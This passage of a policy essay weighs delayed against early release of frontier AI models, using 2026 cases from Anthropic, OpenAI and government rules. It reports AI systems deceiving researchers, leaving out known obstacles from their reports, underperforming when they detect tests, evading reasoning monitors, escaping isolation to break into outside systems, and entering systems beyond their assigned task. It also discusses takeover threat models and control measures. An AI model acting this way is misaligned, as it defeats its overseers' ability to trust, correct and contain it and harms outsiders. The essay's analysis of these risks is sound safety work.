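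### When a stronger model arrives first

A planner who learns about a system in the first period applies that knowledge to the same system in the second. If AI models are replaced as quickly as those in Google's Flash series, the planner may learn about a model too late to apply that knowledge to it.

Suppose the old system is still in use in the second period with probability r. Otherwise a new one has replaced it, what the planner learned about the old system doesn't apply, and the chance of harm is again 30%. Without further evidence, the planner won't release the new system. Immediate release of the first system is then worth −0.2 + 0.63r, so it is worthwhile only if r is above about 0.32. Possible replacement also makes testing less valuable, because the results may no longer apply, but testing doesn't expose the public to harm in the meantime. At r = 0.5, tests need to find only a little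 over half of harms for delay to be the better choice, compared with 75% when the system is certain to remain in use.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), by Tewari, an investor at Omega Venture Partners, studies a related decision faced by companies installing AI rather than developers releasing it. A company can install a system fully, run a pilot or wait. Faster progress can make full installation less attractive now if the company expects much better AI soon and its installed system would capture little of the improvement. A pilot remains worthwhile if it builds skills that the company can use with whatever system comes next.

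The same distinction applies to what developers learn from release. A list of one model's faults loses most of its value when the next model replaces it, but a new test, a better monitor or a collection of real conversations to replay can remain useful for several generations. How much r matters therefore depends partly on whether developers turn the failures they fix into reusable tests, monitors or data, and on how closely the next model resembles the last.

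## Limited release, delay and use inside the company

In the economic models, a system does no harm until people outside the company use it. But when a developer postpones a model's release, its own staff often keep using the model. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the United States government all narrowed or postponed releases. Whether this made the public safer depends largely on what the developer did in the meantime.

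### Mythos Preview and a head start for defenders

Anthropic began using a first version of its model Claude Mythos inside the company on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. Outsiders learned of the model in March through a data leak. Anthropic announced it in April as Claude Mythos Preview, calling it a "step change" in capabilities. But the company considered it too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security weaknesses, as Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports.

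Anthropic instead gave the model a limited release through Project Glasswing, to organisations that could use it for cyber defence, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes Anthropic as saying it had no plans to make the model generally available but eventually wanted people to be able to use models of the same class safely. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

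If software makers get such a model first, they have some time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window" and expects it to be brief. A head start of a few months protects only the software repaired in that time, and the paper lists old problems that slow defenders down, such as weak access controls and too little money for maintenance.

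On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to the partners who already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not designed Mythos 5 to be "safe for general use", according to *Behold Mythos!*, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards, which Anthropic warned were imperfect. Anthropic says the Fable models' safeguards block or limit what the models do in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

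Fifteen weeks, or about 75 weekdays, passed between the first internal use of Mythos and the release of Fable 5. That is almost four times the 20 business days that the standards recommend for outside evaluators, but Anthropic controlled that time, and an evaluator may have had only a few days of it. The delay was useful even if nobody found anything new about the model, because it gave defenders a head start and gave Anthropic time to prepare a version with safeguards. It's less clear how much the examination achieved, since Anthropic was still only moderately confident that the model had no unknown tendencies that would add to the risk.

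The delay in releasing the riskiest abilities has become a lasting limit on who can use them. Fable 5.2, the public version, and Mythos 5.2, the restricted one, are the same underlying model, but only vetted security teams and life scientists can use Mythos. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

### Restrictions by the American government

Soon after Fable 5's first public release, the American government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. It then restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. In a brief notice, Anthropic cited the government's approval as the reason and mentioned no test results.

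The government also restricted GPT-5.6 because of its capabilities, and the public got the model some weeks after a small group of partners did. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so at least one outside evaluator studied the model around the time of the restriction.

When officials restrict a model because it is very capable, it is hard to know when to lift the restriction, since waiting won't make the model less capable. During the delay, the developer can improve its safeguards, defenders can repair their systems, and officials can learn more about the model. If the government announced which of these it was waiting for, the developer would have a goal, and the public could later judge whether the delay had achieved anything.

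AI Futures Notes observes that the controls on Fable 5 may also have delayed its use inside Anthropic, but did not delay development. While the public and the partners had no access to the models, Anthropic could keep building the next ones.

### GPT-6 Astra and its cancelled successor

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If it reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

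On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, restricting only its cyber abilities.

This approach affects ordinary users little, but it works only if people can't get around the restrictions. According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found in testing that GPT-6.2, the next Astra model it released, resisted jailbreaks less well than before. OpenAI made the model refuse more high-risk requests, which thezvi says only partly solved the problem. The company also planned to limit a version that refuses fewer cyber requests to a smaller group it had approved separately.

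Between these two models OpenAI had planned another, GPT-6.1 Astra, for October. The company expected it to be much better at working without human help. But according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gangwar's (2026) *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI cancelled the release in late September. According to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model had not met the company's requirements for staying within its task, getting authorisation and communicating with the user.

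GPT-6.1 is good evidence that developers can learn about a model's faults by testing it. OpenAI found serious faults before the public had used the model, and it was willing to give up a planned release because of them. The findings came from tests done before the delay, and they were the reason for it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it cancelled GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In most of OpenAI's alignment tests the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model people already had, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor communication with the user had also been one of GPT-6.1's faults. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 is better than the cancelled model.

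GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores on alignment tests therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground.

Outside evaluators disagreed about how much more capable the new model was. OpenAI's own biology tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio found a mixture of improvements and declines, while another evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model sometimes underperformed because it detected that it was being tested. People who each saw only one of these results could have reached very different conclusions about the danger.

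### The objection to delaying release

Each of these decisions was meant to protect people from harm through public access. AI Futures Notes is a blog from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI that automates its own development. The blog argues that such delays may do more harm than good, and tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

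The argument concerns AI takeover, either by a system pursuing goals that no human has or by one acting on behalf of a small group of people. It starts from a cycle in which a developer first uses a model internally to do AI research and help build a more capable successor, then releases the successor. If the successor has the goal of taking over and is able to, it does so. Otherwise, the developer uses it to build the next model.

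In this story the catastrophe happens after a public release, but the model that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals before that release. Once a model with the wrong goals has full control of AI research, testing what it builds just before release is too late.

The author gives four reasons why people would then probably fail to stop the release. The system may be able to appear safe, or to outmanoeuvre its opponents in the political struggle over its release. Competition and the system's great usefulness will create pressure to release it. Even if the developer refuses, the system may escape or somebody may steal it.

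The scenario *AI 2027* illustrates the argument. A system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. The models available to the public are months behind, and only the company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, which is one reason nobody takes effective action. Because the story is invented, it can show how a delay might hide a danger but not how likely that is.

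The gap between a developer's internal and public models can widen even if the release delay stays the same. If a developer finishes a new model every G weeks and releases each one after a delay of D weeks, the public is about D/G generations behind. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a delay of 15 weeks, as with Mythos, puts the public one and a half generations behind. If AI then speeds up research so that a new model takes only five weeks, the same delay puts the public three generations behind.

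In the author's view, a larger gap gives society less time to understand new capabilities and react to them, gives the developer more power over everyone else, and deprives people of useful applications, including tools for coordination and for research on AI safety. Giving access to selected researchers, officials and businesses would preserve some of these benefits, but the author guesses that it would lose most of them.

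The case of Mythos supports only part of this. The public knew about the model for most of the 15 weeks before Fable 5 came out, and could read the findings of Britain's AI Security Institute. So a developer can tell the public about a capability without giving everyone access to it. But the first news came from a leak, about a month after Anthropic started using the model.

The post puts the delay at four months and counting, which overstates it for many purposes. The unrestricted Mythos was still unavailable to the public in late June, four months after 24 February. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, before the government's controls interrupted access. People who want to know what the most capable models can do would have learned a lot from Fable 5, except about the areas its safeguards blocked.

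### When delay may still be right

The author makes an exception for catastrophic misuse, such as a person carrying out a biological or cyber attack with a model's help. Delaying the first models that create a real risk of this probably reduces the danger in the short term. The effect over roughly one to five years is unclear, because releasing a series of models helps people understand the risks and gives more defenders access. The author thinks delay is probably harmful in the long term, but doesn't consider the case conclusive.

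The case for early release also depends on the type of misuse. Biological attacks may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a developer can make a model refuse dangerous biological requests without taking much away from defenders. In cybersecurity, defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. This difference favours releasing a model early with strong biological safeguards, similar to what Anthropic did with Fable.

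A developer might instead permanently keep its public models well behind its best ones, so that defenders always have the better tools. The author takes this strategy seriously but thinks it would require discipline and a lot of money. If the developer or a competitor later abandoned it, the public would face a sudden jump in capability without a chance to prepare.

The post also concedes that release speeds up AI research elsewhere, which the author considers perhaps the biggest disadvantage of release. Other companies can use a released model to automate their research and can train their models on its answers (distillation). Both shorten the time until dangerous systems exist and reduce the leading developer's lead, which it might otherwise use to be careful. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this.

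Developers have started looking for ways around this trade-off. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research, and OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2. If these measures work, developers can release models while helping their competitors less. But the measures also limit outside safety researchers, whose work can look much like capability research.

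The author accepts that delaying release might be a first step towards delaying internal use or development, but argues that people who support a delay for this reason should say so. They also shouldn't count the delay as a success on those grounds unless the further steps follow.

People who mainly fear an attack by a malicious user in the next few months have good reason to delay release, while those who mainly fear that AI research will escape human control have more reason to restrict internal use. Acting on the second fear would reverse the usual order of internal use before release, and the author suggests that developers release models that are nearly able to automate AI research before using them for it. Outsiders could then study such a model before it helped to build another, but the public would be exposed to misuse before the developer had much experience with the model.

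### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had made a related case in January 2025, arguing that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue unintended goals and sabotage research or escape. METR contrasted this with cars and toys, for which testing just before release makes sense because they mostly endanger the people who use them.

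The risk of theft makes training a model harder to undo than releasing it. A company can withdraw a model from the public, but somebody can still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked for better security, monitoring of internal use, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and public rules for deciding when to train more powerful models. It still considered testing before release necessary, and it did not argue for earlier release. METR and AI Futures Notes agree that internal use is a neglected danger, but somebody can accept METR's argument and still favour long delays before public access.

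Eighteen months later, the attack on Hugging Face confirmed that unreleased models can harm outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face. OpenAI said nobody had instructed them to target that company.

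The reduced safeguards make this case a poor guide to how often a model would do such things in ordinary use. But developers need to reduce safeguards to measure dangerous abilities, so the testing itself carries this risk. UA.News reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised real actions in 10 of 122 runs of hacking tests at Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute believes that some of its tasks were very hard or impossible as set up, and that some agents looked for a way around the obstacles. More testing before release can therefore put the public in more danger unless the test environments also improve.

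Such incidents also happen outside hacking tests. On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research health spending got into an Australian government service for medical statistics and then into three more government systems. The service held only aggregate figures, separate from individual records. Australian officials criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report the incident.

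California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the number of incidents doesn't show how serious most of them were.

### OpenAI's reviews at three stages

On 18 November OpenAI published an account of how it now manages risk during research, internal use and release, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The main safeguards change as the model gains access to more systems and people.

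OpenAI tries to contain the model during research. The company concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it couldn't rely on isolation alone, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems with several layers of isolation, and its training environments for frontier models no longer have a live internet connection.

Even then, containment could fail. On 20 September a research model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. That pause would have ended in early October, but Bloomberg said in mid-November that OpenAI had only recently resumed training. The company may have restarted different kinds of work at different times.

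OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. But a person or an automated system must first detect the problem and give the order.

Once a model enters internal use, OpenAI employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, safeguards that block certain actions, and real-time monitoring. The company watches especially for attempts to bypass security or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations.

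AI Futures Notes treats this stage as the most worrying, and OpenAI describes a similar danger in its system card for GPT-6.2, which thezvi quotes. A model that helps with research could change test results, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. Each contribution might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but together they could weaken the safety measures for later models. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the company's High level for AI self-improvement.

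Before release, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misbehaviour at a much larger scale. The earlier reviews are the more important change for the dispute over delay, because they can stop a model before it helps build its successor. How much they achieve depends on the evidence OpenAI demands. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risk, as in other dangerous industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

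OpenAI also judges its own reviews, so its November agreements with outside evaluators matter. Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). That study could help show whether the reviews ever change a decision.

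The evaluators may struggle to get complete information. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and that no standards for such arrangements existed yet. According to thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal.

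### Which step the rules act on

Governments have mostly tied their rules to public release. The table's entries for California, New York and the European Union are based on AI Futures Notes. The entries for the American agreements and framework are based on Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* and Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

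| Rule | Step it acts on | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Before public release | A published report on catastrophic risks, evaluations and the role of outside evaluators | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Before public release | The same kind of report | Yes, from the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Before a model enters the EU market | Notification, evaluations, risk reduction and cybersecurity | Yes |
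| American testing agreements, May 2026 | Before and after public release | Government evaluations and joint research | No |
| American framework, August 2026 | Before wider release | Tests of a model's hacking ability | No |

SB 53's reporting duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a report, but they don't have to wait for approval. A developer that has finished its assessments can publish them on the day of release, so the duty need not delay public access. The duty doesn't guarantee a thorough examination, but it makes a missing examination easier to notice, as it would have if Google had been required to publish a report with the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

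*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, while government bodies check their claims. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. This gives officials information about models the public can't use, but it doesn't require an outsider to test them.

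The EU AI Act is more demanding, and it presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 calculations pose systemic risks. Its Code of Practice also sets one of the 20-business-day standards for outside evaluators, so it could give them time as well as require paperwork. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules, says only that risk assessment "may take place" during development and after release. This leaves a company free to do most of its assessment shortly before release.

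The testing agreements of May 2026 provide most directly for examining AI models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the government's testing centre, evaluate their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated agreements from 2024. CAISI can keep testing a model after its release, so a company doesn't have to postpone a launch until every test is finished. The August framework, which President Trump ordered on 2 June, covers only hacking. The agreements and the framework both depend on companies' willingness to take part, and a company may decline if it thinks a test will delay an important launch.

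The export controls and the restriction on GPT-5.6 postponed public access, but the government has given outsiders little reason to think that the delay was used for much examination. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. None of the five rules in the table requires an outside evaluator to test a model before the developer's own staff use it to build the next one.

Legal liability may affect internal use more than AI Futures Notes expects. The post raises the concern that making developers pay for substantial harm would delay public release without affecting internal use, which it assumes causes no direct harm. But the models that attacked another company, Hugging Face, did so before any release, and California cites that attack in its suit. If courts hold developers responsible for such harm, they will have a financial reason to contain and test their models much earlier.
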